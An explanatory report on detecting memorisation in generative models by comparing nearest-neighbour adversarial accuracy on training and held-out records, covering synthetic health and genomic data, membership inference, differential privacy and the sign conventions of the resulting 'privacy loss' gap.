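# Comparing adversarial accuracy on training and held-out records to detect memorisation in generative models

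## What does it mean for a generative model to memorise its training records?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from examples and produces new examples of the same kind, such as images, text or rows in a table. Sometimes the new examples are close copies of the old ones. When the old ones are medical records or genomes, copying can expose the people they describe. One way to detect copying is to apply an adversary, in practice a simple classification rule, to the real records the model learned from and to other real records from the same population that were not used in training. If the adversary's accuracy differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain, the model's output depends on the particular records it learned from. Researchers have used this comparison mainly on synthetic health and genetic data.

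Suppose a hospital wants outside researchers to study its patients but cannot share their records. Instead, it trains a *generator*, a model that is fitted to real records and then produces synthetic ones. A synthetic record has an age, a sex, diagnoses and test results like a real one, but it doesn't belong to a real patient. Before training, the hospital splits its records at random. It fits the generator to one part, the *training records*, and leaves the rest, the *held-out records* (many papers call them test records), unused until it checks the result.

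Several health bodies have released synthetic data. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, list synthetic versions of English cancer data, French hospital claims and Israel's registry of live births, among others. A generator that follows its training records too closely can reveal information about the people in those records. Pilgram and colleagues warn against assuming that synthetic data must be safe because no synthetic row corresponds to a real person.

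### Overfitting and memorisation

A model *overfits* when it fits its training sample better than it fits the population the sample was drawn from. Overfitting is easy to measure in a model that makes predictions. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, describe overfitting as better performance on the training inputs than on other inputs from the same population. A generator makes no predictions to mark right or wrong, and *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) notes that generative models have no generally accepted notion of overfitting.

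A very simple generator makes the problem visible. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use the kernel density estimator, which produces a synthetic record by picking one training record at random and adding Gaussian noise of width σ to each number in it. Write $N_\sigma$ for the Gaussian bell curve of width σ centred on zero. With $n$ training records $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the probability density at a possible record $x$ is the average height of $n$ such curves, one centred on each training record:

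$$q_\sigma(x) = \frac{N_\sigma(x-x_1) + \cdots + N_\sigma(x-x_n)}{n}.$$

As σ shrinks, the output changes from a blur to near-exact copies of the training records. The likelihood of those records grows without limit, so tuning σ on them alone would produce a model that only copies. The likelihood of held-out records eventually falls, because the bumps around the training points become too narrow to cover them. The classical remedy is therefore to choose σ on held-out data. Many modern generators provide no exact likelihood, however, so a test for them has to work from their output.

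A generator memorises when it stores and reproduces details of individual training records that it could not have learned from the population at large. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can correctly answer a sum that never appeared in its training text, so producing a string does not prove that the model stored it. They divide what a model retains into information about the specific dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, and information about the process that generated the data, which is generalisation. A synthetic patient with diabetes and a metformin prescription is an example of generalisation, because the generator would have learned to pair the two from any few hundred diabetic patients.

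The kernel density estimator with a tiny σ overfits and memorises at once, but the two can come apart. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, treat overfitting as a global property, typically the result of training for too long, and memorisation as a local one. Suppose a single patient in the hospital has some rare combination of conditions. The generator must put a little probability in that region, and that patient's record is the only guide to what belongs there. To measure the effect, they compare the probability of a record $x_i$ under training with it and without it:

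$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \text{ without } x_i).$$

A score of 0 means that the record's presence in the training data did not change its likelihood under the model, and a score of 10 means that its presence made the record about 22,000 times as likely. In experiments with variational autoencoders, a common type of generator, memorisation could appear early in training, and the most memorised records were not always outliers. Language models also memorise passages, even from heavily deduplicated text, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) concludes that overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) separates memorisation that comes from overfitting from memorisation that comes from the data distribution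 itself. A measure of overfitting will therefore detect some memorisation but may miss the rest.

### When copying becomes a privacy harm

A generative model can memorise a good deal without causing a privacy harm, which requires that somebody learns something about a person. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave a health-record model the opening entries of patients' records from its training data and compared its continuations with the actual ones in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. The closest continuations consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results. These were accurate but nearly harmless, whereas a single correct entry for HIV could do real damage.

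A correct guess about a sensitive condition does not prove memorisation either. In the same experiments, the model often predicted HIV for a patient with a very low CD8 cell count, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse, in 31% of runs, for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little beyond a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further investigation because they saw no relevant cue in the prompt. But falls are associated with drinking, so the model may have inferred the alcohol abuse rather than memorised it.

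An inference about a person is a leak if it depends on that person's own record being in the data, and legitimate otherwise. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, start from the principle that releasing a dataset does not violate the privacy of someone who is absent from it and independent of the people in it. The release can still hurt that person. For example, evidence that smokers cost more to treat may raise every smoker's premiums without exposing any smoker's record. They apply the principle to a well-known attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack guessed patients' genetic markers 22% more accurately than general published statistics allowed. It did almost as well against patients who had not been in the training data, and membership accounted for only a 3% improvement. Nearly all of the attack's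 success came from the real relation between genes and dosage, which holds for everyone.

A *membership inference attack* directly targets that difference in an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* describes a simple version in which the attacker already has a patient's record and concludes that it was in the training data if any synthetic record lies within a chosen distance of the patient's record.

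An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something new by finding out that it was in the training data, if the dataset includes only people who meet some condition. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) imagine an insurer that has an applicant's details and a local hospital's synthetic cancer data. If the insurer can establish that the applicant's record was used to train the generator, it learns that the applicant probably has cancer.

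Geneticists faced this problem before it arose with synthetic data. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. By the same reasoning, someone who had a person's genotype could in principle use a study's published table of gene frequencies to work out whether that person had been in its disease group. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to such tables. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) announced that the NIH was reopening them for most of its studies. According to NHGRI's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, the agency knew of no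 reported case of anyone using the tables to match a person to a study, outside research meant to show that it was possible. Most of those it consulted still wanted extra protection for studies of rare or stigmatising traits.

How much membership reveals depends on the dataset and on what the attacker already knew. Shokri and colleagues demonstrated their attack on Texas hospital records and called membership in such data highly sensitive. Francis and Wagner respond that those patients were not selected by disease, so membership reveals only that someone visited a hospital. Pilgram and colleagues make a related point about a registry of people with HIV. If the attacker already knows that every candidate on their list has HIV, membership reveals nothing new. It discloses a diagnosis only when the list also includes people without HIV. Even when a successful attack reveals nothing sensitive,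 it shows the hospital that traces of individual records survive in the output.

*Differential privacy* offers protection of a more formal kind: a mathematical bound on how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. In the definition that Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, give, two datasets $d$ and $d'$ differ by one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs the training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ must satisfy

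$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d')\in S] + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, including one patient's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 4, the limit is about 55 times. Pilgram and colleagues found values of ε in use from 0.1 to above 18, and their expert panel concluded that data holders still need to test the synthetic data itself unless ε is close to zero.

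### Why closeness needs a control

A synthetic record can match a training record without being memorised, so the obvious test, looking for matches, can mislead. Suppose the hospital finds a synthetic 67-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and a metformin prescription, and a training patient who matches her in every field. The population holds many such women, so a good generator should produce some of them even without copying a patient.

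Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, argue that identical matches are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a leak. Real datasets contain duplicates, and representative synthetic data should contain matches at a similar rate. Deleting the matches makes privacy worse, because in a large enough synthetic dataset a record's conspicuous absence would reveal that it had been in the training data. Van Breugel and colleagues observe that a dense cluster of synthetic records may reflect either an overfitted example or a genuine peak in the population, and that the two cannot be distinguished from the synthetic data alone.

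Held-out records provide a baseline for detecting memorisation. They are drawn at random from the same population as the training records, but the generator had no access to them, so any resemblance between them and the synthetic records arises because people resemble one another. If the training records are systematically closer to the synthetic records than the held-out records are, the extra similarity must come from training.

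To measure memorisation, Platzer and Reutterer find the nearest training record to each synthetic record, and the nearest record in a held-out set of equal size. They report the share of synthetic records that are closer to the training set, splitting ties evenly. Without memorisation, the two sets are interchangeable and the share should be about 50%. If the sets differ in size, the expected share changes because the larger set is more likely to contain the nearest record. For a hospital with 8,000 training records and 2,000 held-out records, the formula in *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) gives an expected share of 80%.

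Across four public datasets, Platzer and Reutterer found nearly identical distances to training and held-out records for six of seven generators. The exception, synthpop, produced records systematically too close to its training data. They also made crude fakes by replacing some values in training records with other people's, and the comparison detected these even when they had replaced many of the values. One of the six generators came from Platzer's own employer, MOSTLY AI, so independent replication would be useful, but the detection of the crude fakes does not depend on that product's result.

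Other researchers build the control differently. Meehan and colleagues measure how far synthetic records and fresh real records each lie from the training data. If a generator copies, its records lie closer than the fresh ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses the distances between two separate sets of real records to decide what counts as unusually close. *CDMD* (2026), which presents a new generator for tables, still compares distances to training and held-out records as part of its evaluation.

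### Chance level and balanced accuracy

An adversary can replace the count of near neighbours. It receives one record at a time and chooses between two answers. If both answers are correct equally often, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 0.5, called the *chance level*.

Plain accuracy is misleading when the two groups differ in size. With 100 real and 900 synthetic records, an adversary that always answers "synthetic" is right 90% of the time without distinguishing the groups. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the success rates on the two groups. This adversary classifies 0% of the real records and 100% of the synthetic ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

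How far an attacker can trust a positive answer depends on the proportion of candidates that are members, which balanced accuracy does not take into account. Francis and Wagner give the example of a membership attack that flags every member and wrongly flags 5% of non-members, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.975. About 95% of its flags are correct if half the candidates are members, but only around 17% are correct if 1% are members.

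*Adversarial accuracy* is the balanced accuracy of an adversary that labels each record real or synthetic according to its nearest neighbour. Unlike a membership attacker, the adversary does not try to determine whether a record was used in training. The hospital brings in that information by running the adversary twice against the same generator, once with the training records as the real data and once with the held-out records.

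## How is the gap computed, and why would copying open it?

Yale, Dash and colleagues gave this two-run comparison its best-known form in *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Health Data* (2019). They wanted realistic patient records for teaching data science, because US privacy law severely limits access to real ones. They therefore needed to know whether a generator produced new patients or reproduced the ones in its training data. They took the adversary's accuracy on held-out records (Test AA) minus its accuracy on training records (Train AA) and called the difference "privacy loss". This report calls it "the gap" because differential privacy uses "privacy loss" for an unrelated quantity.

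### Four distances and two halves

The method compares a set $T$ of $n$ real records with a set $S$ of $n$ synthetic ones, treating each record as a point whose coordinates are its column values. Yale and colleagues first standardise every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a column of large numbers such as platelet counts would dominate the distances. They add that, strictly, one should compute the mean and standard deviation from the training data and use the same values for the held-out data.

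The adversary then needs four distances:

- $d_{TS}(i)$, from real record $i$ to the nearest synthetic record
- $d_{TT}(i)$, from real record $i$ to the nearest other real record
- $d_{ST}(i)$, from synthetic record $i$ to the nearest real record
- $d_{SS}(i)$, from synthetic record $i$ to the nearest other synthetic record

The search for a record's nearest neighbour in its own set excludes the record itself. Statisticians call this exclusion the leave-one-out rule. Without it, each record's nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero, and the adversary would label nearly every record correctly.

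Adversarial accuracy is

$$AA_{TS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(d_{TS}(i) > d_{TT}(i)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(d_{ST}(i) > d_{SS}(i)\big)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first average is the real-side half, the share of real records whose nearest neighbour is another real record. The adversary labels those records correctly. The second average is the synthetic-side half, the share of synthetic records that it labels correctly. *Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks* calls the halves AA-truth and AA-syn and gives both, since a high value in one can offset a low value in the other.

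The formula compares each distance with the spacing of the records nearby. A synthetic record 0.1 units from a patient's record is suspicious if other patients' records in that region lie 2 units apart, but unremarkable if they lie 0.05 apart. The adversary needs no training, and its only setting is the choice of distance, which Yale and colleagues leave open ("Euclidean or otherwise").

To get the gap, they run the adversary on four datasets of equal size: the training records $R_{tr}$, the held-out records $R_{te}$, and two synthetic sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ drawn separately from the same generator:

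$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[AA_{R_{te}A_2} - AA_{R_{tr}A_1}\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the synthetic sets. Later users often draw only one synthetic set. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, which calls the gap "NNAA risk" (for nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy), compares the same synthetic records with both real sets. The expected gap is the same with one set or two, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from the same generator and the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, but the variability of a single estimate changes.

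### An example with twelve numbers

In this example, each record is a single number. The training records are 0, 2, 10 and 13, and the held-out records are 5, 6, 11 and 12.5. The generator copies each training record and adds 0.1, producing 0.1, 2.1, 10.1 and 13.1.

Every training record now has a synthetic record 0.1 away, while the nearest other training record is 2 or 3 away. The adversary therefore labels all four training records synthetic. The synthetic records have the same spacing, so it labels all four of them real. All eight labels are wrong, so Train AA is 0.

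An accuracy of 0 is as informative as an accuracy of 1, since anyone who reversed every answer would be right every time.

The held-out records give a different result:

| Record | Kind | Nearest of the other kind | Nearest of its own kind | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | held-out | 2.1, at distance 2.9 | 6, at distance 1 | right |
| 6 | held-out | 2.1, at distance 3.9 | 5, at distance 1 | right |
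| 11 | held-out | 10.1, at distance 0.9 | 12.5, at distance 1.5 | wrong |
| 12.5 | held-out | 13.1, at distance 0.6 | 11, at distance 1.5 | wrong |
| 0.1 | synthetic | 5, at distance 4.9 | 2.1, at distance 2 | right |
| 2.1 | synthetic | 5, at distance 2.9 | 0.1, at distance 2 | right |
| 10.1 | synthetic | 11, at distance 0.9 | 13.1, at distance 3 | wrong |
| 13.1 | synthetic | 12.5, at distance 0.6 | 10.1, at distance 3 | wrong |

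Both halves are 0.5, so Test AA is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Yale and colleagues would draw a second synthetic set for this comparison. Here it would be identical to the first, because this generator always adds exactly 0.1.

### Why one population gives 0.5

Suppose that a generator were perfect, so that its records followed the same distribution as the real ones and were independent of them. Pool $n$ real and $n$ synthetic records and pick one of the real ones. Of the remaining $2n-1$ records, $n-1$ are real and $n$ are synthetic. Their positions have nothing to do with their labels, so each is equally likely to be the nearest. The adversary is right if the nearest one is real, which has probability

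$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

The same argument applies to a synthetic record, so this is also the expected value of AA. It is slightly below 0.5 because a record cannot be its own neighbour. It is 0.43 with 4 records in each set, 0.495 with 50 and 0.4997 with 1,000. If both comparisons use the same $n$, the shortfall cancels when the hospital subtracts Train AA from Test AA.

The program *nnAA.py* (Pedersen, 2021), from a code repository at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Yale's institution, corrects AA so that it can be read by itself. It credits the adversary with $1/n$ for each record whose nearest neighbour is of the other kind and whose second-nearest is of its own. Under a perfect generator that pattern has probability $n/(4n-2)$, so the credit adds $1/(4n-2)$ on average, which is exactly the amount by which the expected uncorrected AA falls short of 0.5.

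Pedersen's program also treats ties differently, which matters because ties are common when records consist of diagnosis codes and yes/no fields. In the original formula, a tie makes the strict inequality false, so it counts as an error by the adversary and lowers AA. Pedersen's program computes the score twice, once counting ties as errors and once counting them as correct, and averages the two.

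*TimEHR* (2024), which presents a generator for medical time series, adds a third run that compares the training records with the held-out records and uses no synthetic data. A random split should score about 0.5 here too. If it doesn't, the two real sets differ, and the held-out records are a poor control for testing the generator.

### Nearest neighbours as a two-sample test

Statisticians were mixing two sets of points and checking which ones were neighbours long before synthetic data. They developed the method for the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Weiss (1960), in *Two-Sample Tests for Multivariate Distributions*, drew a sphere around each point of one sample, sized by the distance to its nearest neighbour in that sample, and counted the points of the other sample inside.

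Schilling (1986), in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, used a quantity very close to AA. He pooled the samples, found the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point, and computed the share of neighbours that came from the same sample as the point. For samples of equal size and $k = 1$, that share is AA. He tested it on 50 flowers from each of two similar species of iris, using only sepal length and width, the measurements on which the species differ least. The share was 0.600 with three neighbours and 0.615 with ten, both too far above 0.5 to be plausibly due to chance.

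The baseline of Schilling's share depends on the relative sizes of the samples. If the samples make up fractions $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ of the pool and come from the same distribution, the expected share approaches $\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2$, which is 0.625 for a 25%/75% split. Balanced accuracy removes this effect. In the same pool, its two terms would be about 0.25 and 0.75, which still average 0.5.

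Henze (1988), in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test Based on the Number of Nearest Neighbor Type*, proved that when the two distributions are equal, the limiting distribution of this count doesn't depend on the common distribution. The result holds for any distance derived from a norm, including Euclidean distance. The chance level of 0.5 therefore doesn't have to be recalculated for each hospital's data, at least for continuous measurements. Both proofs assume continuous densities, so ties need separate handling.

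Schilling's analysis also explains why copying pushes the score in an unusual direction. Let $f$ be the density of the real records and $g$ the density of the synthetic ones. If the two samples are independent and of equal size, his formula for the expected share in large samples reduces to

$$1 - \int \frac{f(x)\,g(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx.$$

The integral is ½ and the share is 0.5 when $f$ and $g$ are the same, and they are 0 and 1 when the two densities don't overlap. No pair of densities gives a share below 0.5, because $fg/(f+g)$ is never larger than $(f+g)/4$, which integrates to ½. So in large samples, a generator that fits the population badly can only raise the score. An expected score below 0.5 requires the samples to depend on each other.

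Copying creates that dependence because it places a synthetic record next to a particular real one. Schilling had no reason to look for such pairs, and his test rejects equality only for large values. Small values are the informative ones for detecting memorisation.

Train AA alone isn't enough because poor fit raises it and copying lowers it, so a generator with both faults could score the ideal 0.5. Poor fit also raises Test AA, but copying doesn't lower it because the held-out records have no copies. If Test AA is 0.7 and Train AA is 0.5, poor fit affects both, and the difference of 0.2 suggests dependence on the training records.

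Two groups of machine-learning researchers described something close to the gap before 2019. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) train a classifier on part of a mixture of real and generated examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. One of their classifiers uses nearest neighbours, but it uses about $\sqrt{n}$ of them and a separate test portion instead of the leave-one-out rule. They note that a good generator which doesn't overfit should get similar scores against its training set and a test set. In a footnote they add that a memorising generator could be detected even without the training set, because a large enough sample from it would repeat rows that appear only once in real data.

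Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, went further and computed the difference. Their score is the leave-one-out accuracy of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images, which is the same as AA. They note that it falls to 0% if the generator reproduces its whole training sample. To simulate overfitting, they replaced generator output with a mixture of real photographs of faces and bedrooms, some from the training set and the rest from a held-out set. They compared this mixture with the training images and with a separate validation set. The validation score minus the training score, which they informally call a "generalization gap", grew as the share of training images in the mixture increased.

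Suppose a generator reproduces a fraction $c$ of its training records with tiny changes and draws the rest of its output afresh from the population. The adversary misclassifies the copied records and their copies, and classifies roughly half of the others correctly, so Train AA is about $(1-c)/2$. Test AA stays near 0.5, so the gap is about $c/2$. Copying one record in ten would open a gap of about 0.05.

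Yale and colleagues describe their metrics as novel and cite none of this earlier work. Their contribution was to present the difference as a measure of privacy and apply it to tables of patient records.

### Good fit, underfitting and overfitting

According to Yale and colleagues, if the generator fits well, the adversary cannot separate real from synthetic records in either run, so Train AA and Test AA are both about 0.5 and the gap is about 0. If it overfits completely, Train AA is near 0, Test AA is around 0.5 and the gap approaches 0.5.

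A generator that only copies its training set does well on the held-out records. The hospital split its records at random, so a copy of the training set is in effect a second sample of real patients, and the pooling argument again gives a Test AA of 0.5. Yale and colleagues describe this result as "poor test resemblance", which is misleading because the same 0.5 marks perfect resemblance in a generator that fits well. The copier's output does resemble the held-out patients, but its fault is that it resembles the training patients far more.

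An underfitted generator also has a gap near 0, in its case because the synthetic records represent both real sets equally badly. If the synthetic records in the example were 100, 101, 102 and 103, every real record would be at least 87 units from the nearest synthetic one and at most 3 from another record of its own set. The adversary would make no mistakes in either run, so Train AA and Test AA would both be 1 and the gap would be 0.

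A less extreme case is a generator that has learned only the average age and the average blood pressure. Its patients differ from real ones in many ways, but they differ from training and held-out patients to the same degree, because no single training record has influenced the output much. Yale and colleagues say that privacy is preserved here, though the data may not be very useful. A gap near 0 can therefore occur with either excellent or worthless synthetic data, and a reader needs Train AA and Test AA to tell which it is.

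### The Parzen-window demonstration

Yale and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with the kernel density estimator, which they call Parzen windows. They drew 50 training points and 50 test points from a half circle with random scatter, then generated two artificial sets of 50 points at each of three kernel widths.

With a wide kernel, the artificial points spread well away from the arc. Real points mostly have real neighbours, so both accuracies are high. At a well-chosen width, the artificial points follow the arc about as loosely as the real ones, and the adversary can no longer tell the two apart. With a very narrow kernel, each artificial point sits almost on top of a training point.

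They also plotted the accuracies as the kernel width shrank. Train AA kept falling but Test AA did not, so the gap opened only once the kernel was narrower than the data justified. They place the best compromise near the width where the adversary's accuracy crosses 0.5. Their plot also marks one standard deviation of the gap, because with 50 points some of the difference is noise.

The textbook values for overfitting, a Train AA of 0 and a Test AA of 0.5, apply to a generator that copies each training record exactly once. A Parzen estimator usually picks its starting records with replacement, so 50 draws from 50 records would miss about 18 of them on average and repeat some of the others. The missed records would have no copy beside them, which would keep Train AA above 0 however narrow the kernel. The repeats would lie next to each other, which would raise Test AA above 0.5. Overfitting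 still opens a wide gap, but both accuracies are higher than they would be if each record were copied once.

### Six methods on intensive-care records

The main experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. It covers about 40,000 patients, with their demographics, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, and an indicator of whether each died in intensive care. Yale and colleagues compared six ways of producing a dataset from it:

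- A Wasserstein GAN, the method they advocate, trains a generator network against a second network that compares its output with real records.
- The Gaussian multivariate method uses only the mean of each column and the covariances between columns.
- The Parzen-window method uses a kernel width fitted to the data.
- The additive noise model predicts each column from all the others and adds Gaussian noise. They deliberately built it from a few deep decision trees so that it would overfit.
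- A method labelled "Differential Privacy" obfuscates parts of the real records.
- Copying releases the original data unchanged, as a reference point.

They also measured the usefulness of each method's output by training a logistic regression on it to predict which patients died, then testing the regression on real held-out patients.

| Method | Train AA | Test AA | Gap | Balanced accuracy of mortality prediction |
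|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian multivariate | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Parzen windows, fitted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Additive noise model, overfitted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| "Differential Privacy" | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Copy of the original data | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The figures for the Wasserstein GAN look inconsistent, since 0.51 minus 0.50 is not 0.00, but rounding can account for the difference.

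The copy scores exactly as the definition predicts, and the overfitted noise model scores the same. These rows show that the gap responds to wholesale copying in a real medical table with many columns of different kinds, as it does on a half circle. They provide little evidence of how well it detects milder copying, because no method listed has a gap between 0.02 and 0.47.

The Gaussian method matches the underfitted pattern. Both of its accuracies are slightly above 0.5, and a classifier trained on its output predicted deaths no better than chance. The table doesn't give the sampling noise, so we can't tell whether the method's gap of 0.02 differs from zero.

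The last column shows why usefulness alone is a poor basis for choosing a generator, since the most useful outputs were the unchanged and nearly unchanged data. Exposing the data doesn't guarantee usefulness either. The overfitted noise model scored only 0.51 while, in Yale and colleagues' words, "completely exposing the original data". Among the methods with gaps near 0, the Wasserstein GAN was the most useful. It also met a condition set by the researchers' health-care partners that only a compact model, and no actual records, could leave the secure environment. The Parzen method failed that condition because it has to store its training records to work.

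*Assessing privacy and quality of synthetic health data* (2019), a follow-up to the same work, found another weakness in the Parzen method, which failed a membership inference test despite its small gap.

### What the "Differential Privacy" row measured

Yale and colleagues explain that the method labelled "Differential Privacy" protected only the quasi-identifiers, a small subset of the columns. Its gap of 0.47 therefore doesn't show that differential privacy fails to prevent memorisation.

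A quasi-identifier is a field that doesn't name anyone but can help identify a person when combined with other information. Sex, date of birth and postcode are the standard examples, and Steier and colleagues cite research in which those three together singled out between 63% and 87% of the US population. Obscuring quasi-identifiers makes it harder to link a record to a name, but it doesn't change the other columns, which in MIMIC-III hold the vital signs, diagnoses and procedures.

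The adversary measures distance over all the columns. If a patient's age changes but most of the other values stay the same, the altered record is still much closer to its original than to any other patient's record. The adversary was wrong about almost every record in the training comparison, and Train AA was 0.05, only slightly above the 0.00 of an untouched copy.

Differentially private training is a different procedure, which adds randomness during fitting to limit the influence of each whole record, including its diagnoses. The 0.47 is evidence that the gap can detect partly disguised records. It is not evidence against differentially private generators, because none of the six methods used this kind of training.

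### Later versions of the measure

Yale, Dash and colleagues developed the metrics further in *Generation and evaluation of privacy preserving synthetic health data* (*Neurocomputing*, 2020). They renamed their Wasserstein GAN "HealthGAN", again compared it with five other methods, and concluded that it offered the best privacy, with output about as realistic and useful as that of the others. To test usefulness more directly than a single prediction task could, they also used synthetic data to replicate three published medical papers and set students a data-analysis challenge.

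Other researchers adopted the gap, and Steier and colleagues describe the underlying accuracy as an "increasingly referenced" privacy metric. Some score it in the opposite direction, so the sign that indicates copying has to be checked in each paper. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, 2026) uses the original definition, Test AA minus Train AA. It computes the gap for synthetic tables from TabPFN, a model for tabular data, with and without information about which columns cause which. This checks whether synthetic data that looks more realistic because of the causal information has also moved closer to the particular records it was built from.

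## Is a high training score or a low one the warning sign?

Either can be, depending on what the score measures. AA is high when the adversary can tell real records from synthetic ones. Copying training records makes this harder, so a Train AA of 0 beside a Test AA of 0.5 is a sign of overfitting. This is the reverse of the pattern in predictive models, which do better on training data than on new data when they overfit. If a score instead rises when real records closely match synthetic ones, copying raises it on the training records, and the warning sign is a training score higher than the held-out score.

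### Turning one score into the other

Subtracting AA from 1 gives *matching success*, the rate at which records have a nearest neighbour of the other kind, averaged over the real and the synthetic records. For a generator that copies each training record once, matching success is 1.0 on the training records and about 0.5 on the held-out ones. The order of subtraction has to change with the score:

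$$(1-\text{Train AA})-(1-\text{Test AA})=\text{Test AA}-\text{Train AA}.$$

The privacy loss is the training score minus the held-out score for matching success, but the held-out score minus the training score for adversarial accuracy (AA). Both give +0.5 for a model that copies its training records. Someone who switches scores but keeps the order of subtraction will report −0.5 for that model. Because a higher "privacy loss" sounds worse, readers may mistake −0.5 for excellent privacy.

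Yale and colleagues also call Train AA and Test AA "resemblance losses". This name is confusing because a lower loss is normally better, but here a loss of 0 on the training records is the worst result for privacy.

*Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares five generators of patients' diagnosis histories. It uses the standard formula for AA and subtracts in Yale's order, but it wrongly describes AA as the likelihood that a record is closer to the other dataset than to its own, which is matching success. Anyone who programmed that description instead of the formula would reverse the sign of every gap.

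### The arithmetic of a membership attack

In a membership inference attack, the attacker flags the records they believe were used in training, so a high score on the training records means success. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines *membership advantage* through a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a training record or a fresh record from the population, and the attacker guesses which it is. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. This equals the share of training records the attacker flags minus the share of fresh records they flag. In practice, held-out records are used as the fresh ones.

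The share of training records that an attack flags means little without the share of held-out records it flags. Suppose an attack flags 90% of the training records and 50% of the held-out records. It correctly classifies 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Its advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is also 2 × 0.7 − 1.

The held-out figure depends on where the attacker sets the threshold. Jiang and colleagues' attack flags the half of the candidates closest to the synthetic data. They use equal numbers of training and held-out records, so each extra training record flagged means one fewer held-out record flagged. If the attack flagged 90% of the training records, it would flag 10% of the held-out ones, and its advantage would be 0.8.

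*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead reports the largest difference over all thresholds. This maximum cannot be negative, because a threshold that flags no records gives a difference of 0. Chance alone will usually make it slightly positive.

Yeom and colleagues prove that no attack on a model with ε-differential privacy can have an advantage above $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105. Once ε passes about 0.69, the limit exceeds 1, the largest advantage possible, and so no longer constrains the attack.

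The real-side half of AA contains a membership test of the same form, which flags a real record if its nearest neighbour is synthetic. The share flagged is 1 minus the real-side half, so the advantage is the real-side half on held-out records minus the real-side half on training records. In the earlier example with twelve numbers, the test flags all four training records and two of the four held-out ones, for an advantage of 0.5. An outside attacker could not apply it exactly, because it compares each training record with the other training records, but a hospital checking its own generator has those records.

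### High success on both sets

An attack that flags every record catches 100% of the training records but has an advantage of 0. An attack that flags 95% of the training records and 95% of the held-out ones also has an advantage of 0. Its high training score shows that the synthetic patients resemble the population or that the threshold is too loose, but it is not evidence of memorisation.

One half of AA can show the same pattern. In *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models*, Kenneweg, Dandinasivara and colleagues (2025) tested a model on data from the 1000 Genomes Project. The real-side half was 0 for both training and held-out genomes. Every real genome's nearest neighbour was synthetic, so matching success on the real side was 1.0 on both sets. The synthetic-side half was 0.99 on the training run and 1.0 on the held-out run, so nearly every synthetic genome's nearest neighbour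 was also synthetic.

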